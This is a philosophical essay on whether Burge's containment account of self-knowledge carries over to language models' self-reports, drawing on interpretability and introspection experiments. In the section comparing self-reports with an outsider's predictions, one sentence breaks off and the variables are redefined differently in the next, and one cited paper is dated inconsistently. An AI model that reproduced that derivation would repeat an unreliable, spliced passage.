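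Parent admits that even "I hereby judge that p" can be false. Someone can judge that she hereby judges that p when there is no such act of judging, in which case "hereby" refers to nothing. To close this gap, Parent suggests that in some cases the act of judging serves as its own name. He calls this Lagadonian reference, after the professors of Lagado in *Gulliver's Travels*, who propose holding up objects instead of using words. In these cases, without the act there is no name for it, so the person can't make that kind of second-order judgment at all. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Parent's admission that this is "an unconfirmed posit" and finds little independent evidence for it. The proposal also raises the problem of how a person could tell that she had made a judgment of this special kind rather than an ordinary one that might be false. Parent argues that this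 is possible in certain identifiable contexts.

### True, but perhaps not known

A judgment can be guaranteed to be true without being knowledge. Someone who accepts a theorem because she likes the look of it can't be wrong, since theorems are necessarily true, but she doesn't know that it's true. This leaves open what Oscar needs, besides a judgment that can't be false, to know what he is thinking.

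Boghossian considers three ways Oscar might know his own thoughts and argues that each has a problem. If Oscar inferred them from other beliefs, he would first have to know that he had those beliefs, so if all self-knowledge worked this way he could never get started. If he observed them inwardly, he would learn only their intrinsic properties, but their content depends on their relations to other things. Boghossian compares this to a currency in which all coins look the same and a coin's value depends on which mint produced it, so nobody could learn its value by inspecting it. The third possibility is that Oscar knows his thoughts on the basis of nothing, as he knows "I am here now", which is how Boghossian classifies Burge's account.

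Boghossian's most important objection to accounts of this third kind is that they can't explain people's ignorance and mistakes about their own minds. Against Burge's self-verifying judgments, he argues from memory. If Oscar knows something today and forgets nothing, he should still know it tomorrow. But suppose someone moves him between Earth and Twin Earth without his noticing, and each time his new concepts replace his old ones. Tomorrow he won't know whether today's thought was about water or twater. Boghossian concludes that, since Oscar has forgotten nothing, he never knew. Burge replies, in a passage Kraay quotes, that he never supposed a move takes concepts away. If Oscar keeps his old concepts, his preservative memory could still supply the old thought. Kraay prefers this reply to several others but concedes that it is an empirical claim for which Burge has no scientific evidence.

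Anthony Brueckner's objection doesn't depend on memory. It has the same form as a familiar argument for scepticism about the external world, in which a person doesn't know that she has hands because she can't rule out being a brain in a vat. Gerken (2011), in *Critical Notice of Brueckner's Essays on Skepticism*, describes this form of argument as pivotal in many of Brueckner's essays. The argument relies on a closure principle, which says roughly that people know whatever they can see to follow from what they know. In symbols, with K for "Oscar knows from the armchair that",

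[K(φ) and K(if φ, then not ψ)] → K(not ψ).

Let φ be "this thought of mine is that water is a liquid" and ψ be "this thought of mine is that twater is a liquid". Oscar can see that if φ is true, ψ is false. But if a sceptic suggests that Oscar may have been living on Twin Earth for years, Oscar can't rule out ψ from the armchair, since everything would seem the same to him. So, by the closure principle, he doesn't know φ from the armchair either.

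The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the troublesome consequence slightly differently, as "I am not currently thinking that water2 is wet", where "water2" is the twin concept. In the weak sense of "thinking", however, such a negative judgment is false whenever someone makes it, whether or not Twin Earth exists. The argument is stronger when it concerns one particular thought, as it does here.

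Oscar may not have the concept of twater, in which case he can't consider whether ψ is true. Boghossian thinks Oscar must still be able to rule ψ out. Similarly, if a lot of counterfeit money is in circulation, a person has to be able to rule out that the coin in his hand is counterfeit before he knows it is a dime, even if he has never heard of counterfeiting.

One reply is that knowledge requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. Someone in an ordinary shop knows that he is holding a dime without having checked for every imaginable fake. For most people, twater is as remote a possibility as a perfect forgery, so they can ignore it. Boghossian agrees, but he points out that the alternative becomes relevant for someone who has been moved back and forth, whether or not he is aware of it. The reply also raises a problem about the closure principle. If Oscar may ignore ψ and also knows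 that it is false, he seems to have learned something about his surroundings without investigating them. If he doesn't know that it is false, the closure principle fails.

A difference between the coin and the thought weakens both Brueckner's argument and Boghossian's. Someone holding a counterfeit dime would mistake it for a real one, but Oscar would be right about his thought even if it were a twater thought. His inability to tell water thoughts from twater thoughts never makes him wrong about his present thought, though it does stop him from answering a comparative question, such as whether he is thinking what someone on the other planet is thinking.

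How much this inability matters may depend on what he wants the knowledge for. In *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, Parent (2015) argues that knowing what one thinks is relative to a purpose, and that for at least some purposes an externalist can know it by introspection even when the possibility of XYZ is relevant. Brueckner became one of externalism's most active defenders in the debate over whether it is compatible with self-knowledge. In *A Defense of Burge's "Self-Verifying Judgments"*, Brueckner (2011) even defended Burge on self-verification against an argument by Finn Spicer.

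Oscar still needs some warrant for his judgment, however, or he is no better off than the admirer of theorems. Burge answers that people are entitled to judgments about their own thoughts because critical reasoning requires such judgments. Christopher Peacocke objected in 1996 that this may explain things in the wrong order. It seems that judgments about our thoughts can play a part in critical reasoning because we are already entitled to them, just as a ship's log can settle a dispute about a collision because the officers kept it carefully. If so, Burge may have given a good reason to believe that people have the entitlement, but he hasn't explained where it comes from.

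Peacocke's own explanation is based on redeployment, which means using the same concepts again. When Oscar thinks that water is a liquid, he uses his concept of water, and he uses it again when he ascribes the thought to himself. He doesn't have to identify the concept or distinguish it from similar ones, so it doesn't matter that he couldn't tell his concept of water from his twin's. Burge also drew on this idea in 1998.

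Redeployment is a weaker relation than containment because the thought and the self-ascription can be separate occurrences, so it covers more cases. A woman who decides that the bridge is open and then judges "I believe that the bridge is open" reuses her concepts whether or not the first judgment is part of the second. But redeployment alone doesn't guarantee that she has the state she ascribes to herself. She could even get the content wrong by combining the concepts differently. For example, someone who thought that the dog had chased the postman might report thinking that the postman had chased the dog. To rule out these errors, she has to reuse the whole content with its structure, and her first-order state has to lead her to do so.

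Reliabilists offer a simpler account. They hold that a belief is warranted if the person formed it in a way that reliably produces true beliefs, and no method is more reliable than one that can't produce a false judgment. John Gibbons and Jessica Brown have defended versions of this answer. The usual objection is that reliability isn't enough if the person has no reason to trust the method. Boghossian adapts an example from Laurence BonJour in which Sam is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. Sam believes that the President is in New York, despite what look like live television pictures of the President in Washington. His belief is true and reliably formed, but he still seems unreasonable.

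Oscar isn't much like Sam, since Oscar has no evidence against his judgment. If a reliable judgment counts as knowledge when the thinker has no evidence against it, then Oscar has knowledge, and Brueckner's objection has force only for those who think knowledge requires more. Goldberg and Parent have both suggested that self-verifying judgments count as knowledge if the thinker is also aware, while making them, that they are self-verifying. But this condition would deny such knowledge to small children and to nearly everyone unfamiliar with Burge's work.

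### How little the guarantee covers

McCullagh (2002), in *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, objects that on Burge's account no ordinary thinker could fail to know her own mind, although people often accuse each other of such failures. The reply is that Burge's guarantee covers very few judgments, and many of these accusations fall outside it. Someone who says "You don't really believe that" usually isn't suggesting that the other person is wrong about what she is currently thinking.

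The narrow scope is itself an objection. Boghossian thinks that in the central examples of self-knowledge, a person has a thought and then, immediately afterwards, knows what it was. The later judgment doesn't contain the thought, so it doesn't verify itself. "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" could be false, however short the interval, even though a judgment that contained the thought would have verified itself.

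In 1996 Burge described cogito-like judgments as "a significant segment of our everyday mental activity". Two years later he called self-verifying judgments "just a small sub-class" of the self-knowledge on which people have special authority. Kraay, who quotes both remarks, doubts that anyone could settle how common these judgments are by counting them. Other people can't observe them, and a person who looks for them in herself will probably produce more by looking.

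Macdonald (2014), in *In My 'Mind's Eye'*, describes everyday cases in which a thought and the judgment about it seem to be two separate states, with the first causing the second. In one example, a woman driving home from work reaches a familiar junction and realises that she has been going over that day's promotion interview instead of concentrating on the road. Her thoughts were there before she noticed them, and noticing them is a further event. In another example, Joe tries to remember which opera he has been wanting to see. *Aida* comes to mind, and on that basis he judges that he remembers wanting to see it. Macdonald argues that people in such cases could misidentify what they were thinking without being irrational. If she is right, brute errors, which Burge excludes, are possible even about thoughts that are going on at the time.

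Burge can reply that he relies on the entitlement argument for these cases and never explained them by containment. He grants that the judgment must also be reliably connected to the thought. But Peacocke's objection threatens the entitlement argument, and containment does not help answer the objection.

People's knowledge of their reasons is even less secure. In a well-known study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. A shopper who judges "I am thinking that this pair is the best made" may well be right about that thought, but she could still be wrong about why she chose the pair.

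For beliefs, many philosophers turn to a suggestion by Gareth Evans, which Wright (2020) quotes in *Eyes Directed Outward*. If someone asks Evans whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he considers the same things as he would if asked whether there will be one. He looks at the world rather than into himself. Accounts based on this idea are called transparency accounts. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, argues that the method doesn't yield knowledge of dispositional beliefs, partly because using it may create a new belief rather than reveal an old one. Someone who has never thought about the chances of a war may make up her mind when asked, in which case she learns what she believes now but not what she believed that morning.

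Borgoni argues that transparency can't also explain the cases that Burge explains by containment, and so can't be the one method that accounts for everything, because the procedure doesn't generate the kind of thought that a cogito-like judgment requires. One difficulty is that the thinker first settles a question about the world and then ascribes the answer to herself, whereas in a cogito-like judgment she has the thought and ascribes it in the same act. Another is that the procedure leads only to thoughts that she takes to be true. A person can correctly judge "I am hereby thinking that the moon is made of cheese", but she would never reach that judgment by considering what the moon is made of.

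## What containment would amount to in a language model

Suppose a language model reads a short story in which Anna puts the keys in the drawer. When asked what it is representing, it writes "I am representing that the keys are in the drawer". I use "representing" instead of "thinking" because a network may represent things whether or not it thinks. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published work applying Burge's containment argument to sentences like this one. Cappelen and Dever come closest in *Introspective Machines* (2024), where they argue that language models may be able to introspect, possibly better than people can. They discuss five objections, the first being that training data gives a model no direct route to self-knowledge.

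The clause about the keys could get into the model's report in four ways.

- Production: writing the clause makes the network represent that the keys are in the drawer, whatever it represented before.
- Carry-over: the activations that the network computed while reading the story supply the content of the clause.
- Separate description: the network forms a further state that describes the first one, and the report comes from that.
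- Causal bypassing: the words come from the prompt or from habits acquired in training, and the state plays no part.

These can combine. Production accompanies all the others, because a model can't write the report without writing the clause.

### True but cheap

Each token a model writes becomes input for its next run. By the end of the report, the model has therefore processed the words "the keys are in the drawer" twice, once in the story and once in its own answer. (It processes the second "drawer" only when it runs again to choose the full stop.) If processing the clause counts as representing that the keys are in the drawer, the report is true by the time it ends. It would then be true even if the keys were in a coat in the story, because the model would still have processed the clause in its own answer.

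This is the closest a language model comes to Burge's pure cases, in which "I am thinking that p" means only that the thought is in my mind. But Burge's guarantee applies only when the thinker makes a judgment, and a model only has to read the sentence. If a user types "I am representing that the keys are in the drawer" into the chat, the network processes the same clause and represents the same thing. In much the same way, the sentence "You are now reading about a drawer" printed on a card is true of everyone who reads it, though the card has no insight into its readers.

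A little probability shows how cheap this is. Let S be the event that the network already represented the keys as being in the drawer before it began its answer, and let R be the event that it writes the report. How strongly R supports S depends on the ratio

P(R | S) / P(R | not S).

If the only link between the report and the state is that writing the report produces the state, the model is as likely to write the report without S as with it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The report then doesn't change the odds on S, although the network is certain to represent the clause by the end of the report.

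Burge's argument for an entitlement does not help here, because critical reasoning requires judgments about states that were already active, and production yields only states that the report itself creates.

Production rules out errors about content, as long as the report is about the moment of writing. The model can still be wrong about the attitude, for example if "representing" means taking it to be true that the keys are there. Production doesn't protect a report about an earlier moment, such as "I was representing this when you asked", from error. To show production at work, an experimenter could let the model write "I am representing that the keys are in the" and then force the next word to be "fridge". A decoder, a program that reads the keys' location off the activations, should find the fridge only after the forced word. But any report would show this effect, so it is more useful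 to test the network's state before it writes the clause.

### Carrying a state forward

When the model is about to write "drawer" in its answer, attention can reach back to the story. Call the position in the answer u and the position of "drawer" in the story t. At layer ℓ, an attention operation adds to the vector at u a sum that includes the term

a(u, t) · W h(ℓ, t),

where W is a fixed matrix that extracts part of the story vector h(ℓ, t), and a(u, t) is the proportion set by the match between query and key. The software normally stores the keys and values, so the answer draws on numbers that the network computed only once, while it was reading the story.

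It isn't obvious whether this makes the earlier state part of the report or only a cause of it. A barn causes the judgment that there is a barn without being part of the judgment. Richardson, in *Self Understanding in the Face of Divine Thought Insertion*, compares the relation Burge has in mind to writing on an original sheet of paper instead of adding notes to a photocopy. Attention seems to fall between the two. The stored numbers are the original ones, but u receives an extract of them, which the layer adds to a different vector.

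*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticizes researchers for using the word "feature" both for a content and for the vehicle that carries it. A report that "the drawer feature" is active in the story and again in the answer may mean only that two vehicles have the same content. That would be redeployment, whereas containment requires the same vehicle.

Strict containment is easier to imagine for a state the network has at position u itself. The vector at u could be the network's current representation of where the keys are, which it would also use to answer a question about where Anna should look. Later layers could turn that same vector into the word "drawer", so one state would be both the representation and the basis for the report. A report on what the network represented while reading the story can't be as secure, because it concerns a state at another position.

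If the whole content arrives intact, the network can't misdescribe the state it draws on, since it doesn't describe that state. But it can draw on the wrong state. Burge's argument depends on Oscar not having to find his thought by a label, whereas attention finds what it reads by something like a label, the match between query and key. If the story also said that Ben believes the keys are in the coat, a poor match could bring in Ben's belief, and the model would write "I am representing that the keys are in the coat". This would be faithful to the state it used but wrong about the one it was supposed to report. Part of the content may also be lost. Different attention operations may carry the keys, the drawer and a "not", and if the "not" fails to arrive, the model reports "the keys are not in the drawer" as "the keys are in the drawer".

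The natural test is to swap in activations from a different story. The experimenter runs the model on a second story, in which Anna puts the keys in the vase, and records the activations. She then runs it on the original story and replaces the activations that encode where the keys are with the recorded ones, without changing the text. If the earlier state supplies the content of the report, the model should now write "vase".

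### Describing a state

A swap can't show that the state supplies the content directly, because a network with a good separate description of that state would also write "vase". Suppose the network forms a second state, with its own encoding of the drawer, that represents the first as being about the keys being in the drawer. The second state is then like a library catalogue, which is usually right but has to be updated when a book is moved.

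A description produced this way can contain any kind of error. It may name the coat when the first state is about the drawer, report a state that doesn't exist, or omit one that does. It may also get the attitude wrong, by presenting a claim from a story as the network's own view.

To reveal a separate description, an experimenter would have to change the describing state alone. If the model then reports "vase" but still answers "the drawer" when asked where Anna should look, its report no longer matches the state behind its answer. The experimenter could also change the first state after the description has formed and see whether the report stays the same. If the description is separate, she should be able to disable either state and leave the other working. Under containment, she could remove whatever ascribes the state to the network and leave the representation of the keys in use, much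 as people think about their keys without noticing that they are doing so. But she couldn't remove the representation of the keys and leave a judgment about it with the same content.

It would be hard to show that no separate description exists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* explains that many researchers now suspect networks encode features "in superposition", spread over many neurons that also encode other things. A description encoded this way could easily go unnoticed.

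### Going round the state

The model can most easily get its report right by copying "the keys are in the drawer" from the story. It could also have learned in training that people who have just read something generally say they have it in mind. In both cases the report may be accurate without depending on the state it describes, which researchers call causal bypassing.

Bypassing is a problem even for experiments that intervene. To find out whether a report depends on a state, an experimenter changes the state and sees whether the report changes. She hopes to be studying a chain:

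intervention → state → report.

But the intervention may reach the report by a second path:

intervention → state, and intervention → report.

Rewriting the story so that the keys are in the vase is an intervention of this kind. It changes both what the network represents and the words it can copy, so the report will match the state perfectly even if neither affects the other. Training has the same problem, because examples that teach a model to take risks may separately teach it to call itself a risk-taker. Similarly, a man who has read that most drivers overrate their driving may correctly say that he overrates his, without having noticed himself doing it. He will keep saying so even if he stops overrating it.

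A report that bypasses the state can be wrong in any way, and it is right only while the two effects of the common cause agree. To detect such a report, the experimenter has to change what the network represents about the keys without changing the words in the prompt. This is hard because copying a word also uses activations. The network has to record which word stood at each position, and a crude swap would alter that record too. If a clean swap makes the model answer "the vase" when asked where Anna should look, but its self-report is still "drawer", the report has bypassed the state.

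Even when the report changes, the vector that the experimenter adds for *vase* may only have made the word "vase" more likely, without causing the network to represent the keys as being in one. The usual advice is to find an intervention that could plausibly produce an accurate report only by way of the state. No current method guarantees that an intervention alters one state and nothing else, so the argument depends heavily on that judgment of plausibility.

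### The wrong concept and the wrong environment

A report can get the content of a state wrong in two ways. The model may name the wrong concept, for example by writing "coat" when the state concerns the drawer. Or it may use the right word, but the word's content may differ from the state's because the two depend on different surroundings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the second. "Chicory" and "endive" name two salad greens, but American and British English use the names the opposite way round. Suppose an American recipe puts a model into a state about the plant that Americans call chicory, and the model then reports, in a conversation in British English, "I am representing that the chicory is in the fridge". The report uses the recipe's word, but in British English that word names the other plant.

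Suppose that another community has written texts identical to ours but also applies "drawer" to shallow cupboards. Engineers there train a network from the same starting weights as ours, on the same sequence of tokens. It ends up with the same weights and computes the same activations when it reads the story about Anna. If externalism applies to networks, the two networks have states with different contents, as Oscar and his twin do, even though swapping activations between them would change no numbers.

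Experiments on activations can therefore detect that a model has named the wrong concept, but not this second kind of mismatch. We can't know whether the second kind is possible without knowing what gives the words and the states their content.

### Whether a shared history is enough

Containment would prevent the second error because, as Burge says, there is only one state and so only one content. A separate description lacks this protection. But the state and the description may both get their content from the same training, and that may be enough to prevent the error. Heil's point about people, that the same surroundings fix the contents of a thought and of a judgment about it, would then apply to a language model, with training in place of surroundings.

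1. The model's word "drawer" gets its content from the people who used the word in the training text.
2. The state that the network forms on reading "drawer" gets its content from the same people, because training on their text shaped it.
3. So does any further state that describes the first one and leads the model to write "drawer".
4. The description and the state therefore can't differ in the part of their content that depends on the environment, although the description may still name the wrong concept.

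*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) defends something close to the first step. A model's inputs are only strings of text, but those strings have natural histories, which may be enough to connect the model's words to things in the world. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch argued in 2025 that model-generated text can inherit reference from training data in this way, at least for proper names and what he calls paradigm terms.

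The second step concerns internal states, and SmartCredit, a credit-scoring network that Cappelen and Dever imagine in *Making AI Intelligible*, is a useful model. It gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that the network's causal history does. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases scored by human assessors, and with other data the same program might have ended up assessing people's politics. Cappelen and Dever add that existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings, and they propose a more abstract version that could fit a machine.

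Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, indicates about her. The bank at first replies that the number means nothing by itself, because only the network as a whole assesses anyone. If the bank were right about language models too, the second step would fail. The model's word "drawer" could have content inherited from the training text while the model's internal states had none. The bank's reply is probably too quick, since experimenters can alter an internal state and see what else changes. Chalmers treats effects of this kind as one common guide to what a vector represents.

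*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the first step, arguing that externalism doesn't imply Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion. Saul Kripke, one of externalism's founders, held that borrowing a word's reference from other speakers takes an intention to defer to them, and a model may have no intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) finds a similar requirement in Putnam and calls for experiments on whether models can meet it. It adds that an indirect causal link through training data doesn't guarantee that a model's representations are grounded in the things its words name. If these objections succeed, the contents of the report and the state still can't conflict, but only because neither has any external content.

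A more specific worry is that the word and the state might get their contents by different rules. "Drawer" is a public word for a piece of furniture. What the state represents depends on the correct theory of representation, and Chalmers lists several. On causal theories, a state represents whatever normally triggers it, which in a text-only model would be the word "drawer" and similar words. Informational theories rely more on what the state correlates with in the current environment, which for such a model is again mostly text. On either kind of theory, the network may be representing that the text puts the keys in the drawer, in which case its report would be about furniture but its state would be about words. On teleological theories, content can depend instead on the environment in which the system learned, where writers' choice of words depended partly on actual drawers. The argument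 from shared history needs a theory of this last kind.

The history also has to remain shared. Suppose a software company retrains the model so that "drawer" becomes its name for a kind of folder. The word in the model's answers might acquire the new content while the states the model forms when reading stories keep the old content. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* observes that inheritance connects a model's words to past human uses but doesn't explain what internal organisation lets that connection guide the model's behaviour. That organisation matters because two states with a common origin can later come to function differently, as they might in the retrained model.

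### A photograph of the drawer

A state that did not begin with words is a harder test. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a connecting layer passes them to the language model in place of word vectors. Suppose the model receives a photograph of keys in a drawer and writes the same report as before. The state it reports began in the image encoder, a network that may never have processed a word.

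If the encoder learned from pictures with captions, the argument from shared history still has some force, because the people who wrote the captions used "drawer" as the writers of the text did. If it learned from pictures alone, the state and the word start with no shared history. Suppose many of the pictures showed kitchens with false drawer fronts, which are panels with a handle but no drawer behind them. The encoder might develop a state that responds to both drawers and false fronts, although the word "drawer" applies only to drawers. The report would then use the natural word for the picture, but its content would not match the state's.

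Whether the mismatch is real depends on what the encoder's state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that the causal path from a dog to an activation passes through many stages, such as the pattern of reflected light, and that it is unclear why the activation should represent any particular one. Theories that tie content to function offer an answer, but they face a well-known objection, Davidson's Swampman, a being physically just like a person but with none of a person's history. Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, the paper replies that such a system can acquire contents once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback.

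The same reply would apply to the photograph. Suppose engineers train the encoder, the connecting layer and the language model together, and correct the system whenever it sends someone to look for keys behind a false front. The encoder's state would gradually come to track drawers, and the system would use it to find things in them. The state and the word would agree because of the joint training, even though they began separately. If the engineers trained the connecting layer only to produce plausible captions, the state might go on covering false fronts indefinitely. So a report can inherit external content by separate description, but only if the state and the word answer to the same things in use. A shared past is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

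Carry-over would not completely solve the problem either. It could bring the encoder's state into the report unchanged, but the report ends in a public word, and readers will take "drawer" to mean drawers. In Burge's example, Oscar's word expresses his own concept, so this mismatch doesn't arise. The guarantee also applies to his judgment rather than to a sentence, which is what a language model outputs.

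### What researchers require of introspection

Most researchers who test language models for self-knowledge ask whether the models introspect, and some of their definitions of introspection seem to exclude containment. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state.

The first is accuracy. The second is grounding, which means the description has to depend causally on the state. A model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to is accurate but not grounded. The third is internality, which means the state has to influence the description inside the network and not through the model's earlier output. If the model has already written "Anna should try the drawer", it could infer what it was representing from that sentence. The fourth is metacognitive representation, which means the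 network has to register the fact about its own state before or while reporting it.

Lindsey explains the fourth criterion with an example. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates neurons that drive it to say "love". The model begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The sentence is accurate, but the model did not recognize its state until it finished the sentence. Lindsey therefore excludes reports that merely translate a state directly into words.

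The fourth criterion doesn't rule out the relation Burge described, although carry-over looks like direct translation. It requires the judgment to have a self-ascribing part, and the rest of the judgment can still contain the state. Burge never said that having a thought was enough to know it. In a passage quoted in *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'*, he says that one knows a thought by thinking it "while exercising second-order, self-ascriptive powers". In the example of love, nothing in the network exercises such powers, and the words "I am thinking about" come from the form of the question. A state that contained the representation of love and also marked it as one of the network's own would satisfy both Lindsey and Burge.

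Lindsey looks for self-ascription by asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thought. The planted concept doesn't itself supply the word "yes", so that answer requires a further step. Lindsey accepts that the network might be registering only that something is unusual, and says that the experiments do not demonstrate metacognitive representations directly. Containment would require the self-ascription and the content to come from one state. An answer that says "yes" and names the concept doesn't establish this, because the "yes" might show self-ascription with hardly any content, while the name might show content with no self-ascription.

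Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, which they call privileged access. It must also involve second-order computation, meaning that the network has states that represent something about its first-order states. They compare this to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Similarly, a language model always uses its activations, but to meet the second condition it must also represent them.

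Singh and colleagues argue that one state can vary with another without being about it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold. A similar rule could print the report about the keys whenever a detector picks up the drawer state. The report would be accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in it would represent the state as a state. Similarly, a smoke alarm goes off because of smoke without representing that its own sensor has reacted.

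Singh and colleagues look for a second-order process that experimenters can dissociate from the first-order one. This condition could conflict with containment, because a judgment that contains a state can't survive the loss of that state. But they treat dissociation as a convenient sign to test for, not as part of the definition of second-order representation. An experimenter who considered dissociation essential, and required it in both directions, would exclude Burge's kind of self-knowledge before running any experiment.

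The definition that fits Burge best describes an introspective representation as a subject, "I", that wraps an internal state in an attitude such as believing. The internal state can be a single concept, a whole proposition or another wrapped state. The definition also requires a close connection between the inner state and the outer one. The inner state may cause the outer one, as it does when a separate description succeeds. The outer state may cause the inner one, which is production, or include it as a part, which is containment. Because the definition allows production, it doesn't by itself exclude reports that are true only because making them produces the state they describe.

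Wrapping also takes more than putting the ingredients together, as in Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans*. Adding the vectors for *I*, *believe*, *Anna* and *keys* gives the same sum for "I believe that Anna has the keys" and "Anna believes that I have the keys". So an experimenter who found the concept of the drawer and a representation of the model itself active at the same position would not yet have found a self-ascription.

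*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) sorts models' verbal reports by whether they are self-attributed, on-policy, internal and natural. "On-policy" normally means that the model generated the text itself. This requirement is useful because producing the report about the keys makes it true even when a user typed it.

### Whose state it is

A self-report can get the content and the attitude right and still ascribe the state to the wrong owner. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. In their main example, a model writes a text and then estimates from it whether its temperature setting is high or low. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova objects that the model could do the same with somebody else's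 text. A person who rereads her own muddled paragraph may correctly conclude that its author was anxious, but she could have concluded the same if someone else had written it.

Zakharova argues that such reports lack what philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong that the feeling is hunger, but she can't sensibly wonder whether the feeling is hers or someone else's. When a model infers its temperature from a text, however, it does make sense to ask whether that temperature is its own or another model's.

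The objection is convincing against reports that a model infers from text. It is weaker against carry-over, because the stored activations that the report draws on are normally the model's own, and the model ordinarily can't read another model's. But an experimenter can insert activations from another run or from another copy of the model. Philosophers have argued for decades about the human equivalent, in which a person seems to remember an event from somebody else's past. Gareth Evans held that this is not genuine memory, so it doesn't show that genuine memory is open to the error. Sydney Shoemaker replied that if such cases are possible, memory must always involve an identification. Containment doesn't settle the dispute, because a report can contain an inserted state as easily as any other.

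Zakharova also denies that current models have a persisting subject, because each step of a conversation is a separate processing event and only a written record connects them. This matters less for Burge's present-tense judgments, which require no memory, and Zakharova allows that even a subject lasting for a single run might in principle introspect. But the report about the keys takes around ten runs, and the "I" comes in the first. What the "I" refers to may depend on the kind of text the model is writing. If the model is writing a play in which a robot announces "I am representing that the keys are in the drawer", the network represents the clause while writing it, but the "I" refers to the robot.

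## Comparing a model's self-reports with what an outsider could infer

A report that bypasses the state it describes must get its information elsewhere, such as from the prompt, the model's earlier output or its training data. An outsider often has access to the same information. Researchers can therefore look for bypassing without using the network's activations. They give the same public evidence to an outsider, such as another language model or a simple statistical classifier, and have it predict the state. If the outsider's predictions are as accurate as the model's reports, the model could have produced those reports without drawing on the state.

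A short calculation shows why the comparison works. Let E be the public evidence, S the state and R the report, and suppose that the model produces R from E alone, perhaps with some randomness. For any particular evidence e, the chance that the report is right is

Let S be the model's actual state, R the state it reports, and e the evidence available to an outsider. If R and S are independent given e, the probability that the report is correct is P(R = S | e) = Σₛ P(R = s | e) · P(S = s | e) ≤ maxₛ P(S = s | e). The right-hand side is the probability that the outsider's best guess from e is correct, so the model's report is no more likely to be correct than that guess.

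The right-hand side is the accuracy of the best possible outsider, who always names the most likely state given the public evidence. So if a model's reports are more accurate than this outsider's, they must draw on something other than public evidence.

The outsiders used in these comparisons are not the best possible, so a model's self-reports may be more accurate only because the outsider guesses badly. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model reported without using the state in question, since the model and the outsider may have reached the same answer in different ways. It is also unclear what information should count as public. A network's activations follow from its weights and its input, so an outsider who has both can compute all of them. Researchers therefore have to limit what information the outsider has or how much computing it may do, and they don't all set the same limit.

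### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known version of this design comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. They ask a model how it would answer another prompt, for example what the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" would be. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the experimenters check its prediction by giving it the other prompt in a separate conversation.

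Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour little better than always guessing the most common answer would. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on similar examples of that model's behaviour. On tasks not included in this training, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was under one percentage point.

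Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

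"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) suggests that the model simulates itself, internally working out what it would write and then the property it was asked about. This would explain why models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Training models to predict their own behavior also didn't consistently improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

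### A model's nearest relatives

A model may also predict itself well because it resembles itself more than any other model does. Suppose Ann and Ben grew up in different countries. Ann's opinions about English grammar will probably fit her own speech better than Ben's, even if she has never paid attention to how she speaks. A fairer test would check whether her opinions fit her own speech better than that of a sister who went to the same school.

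Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran this kind of test on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), the difference between the log probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The other was the model's answers to questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-twin.

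Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike. Once they controlled for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment had the same result when it asked models for the better next word in text from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings matter because they have no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

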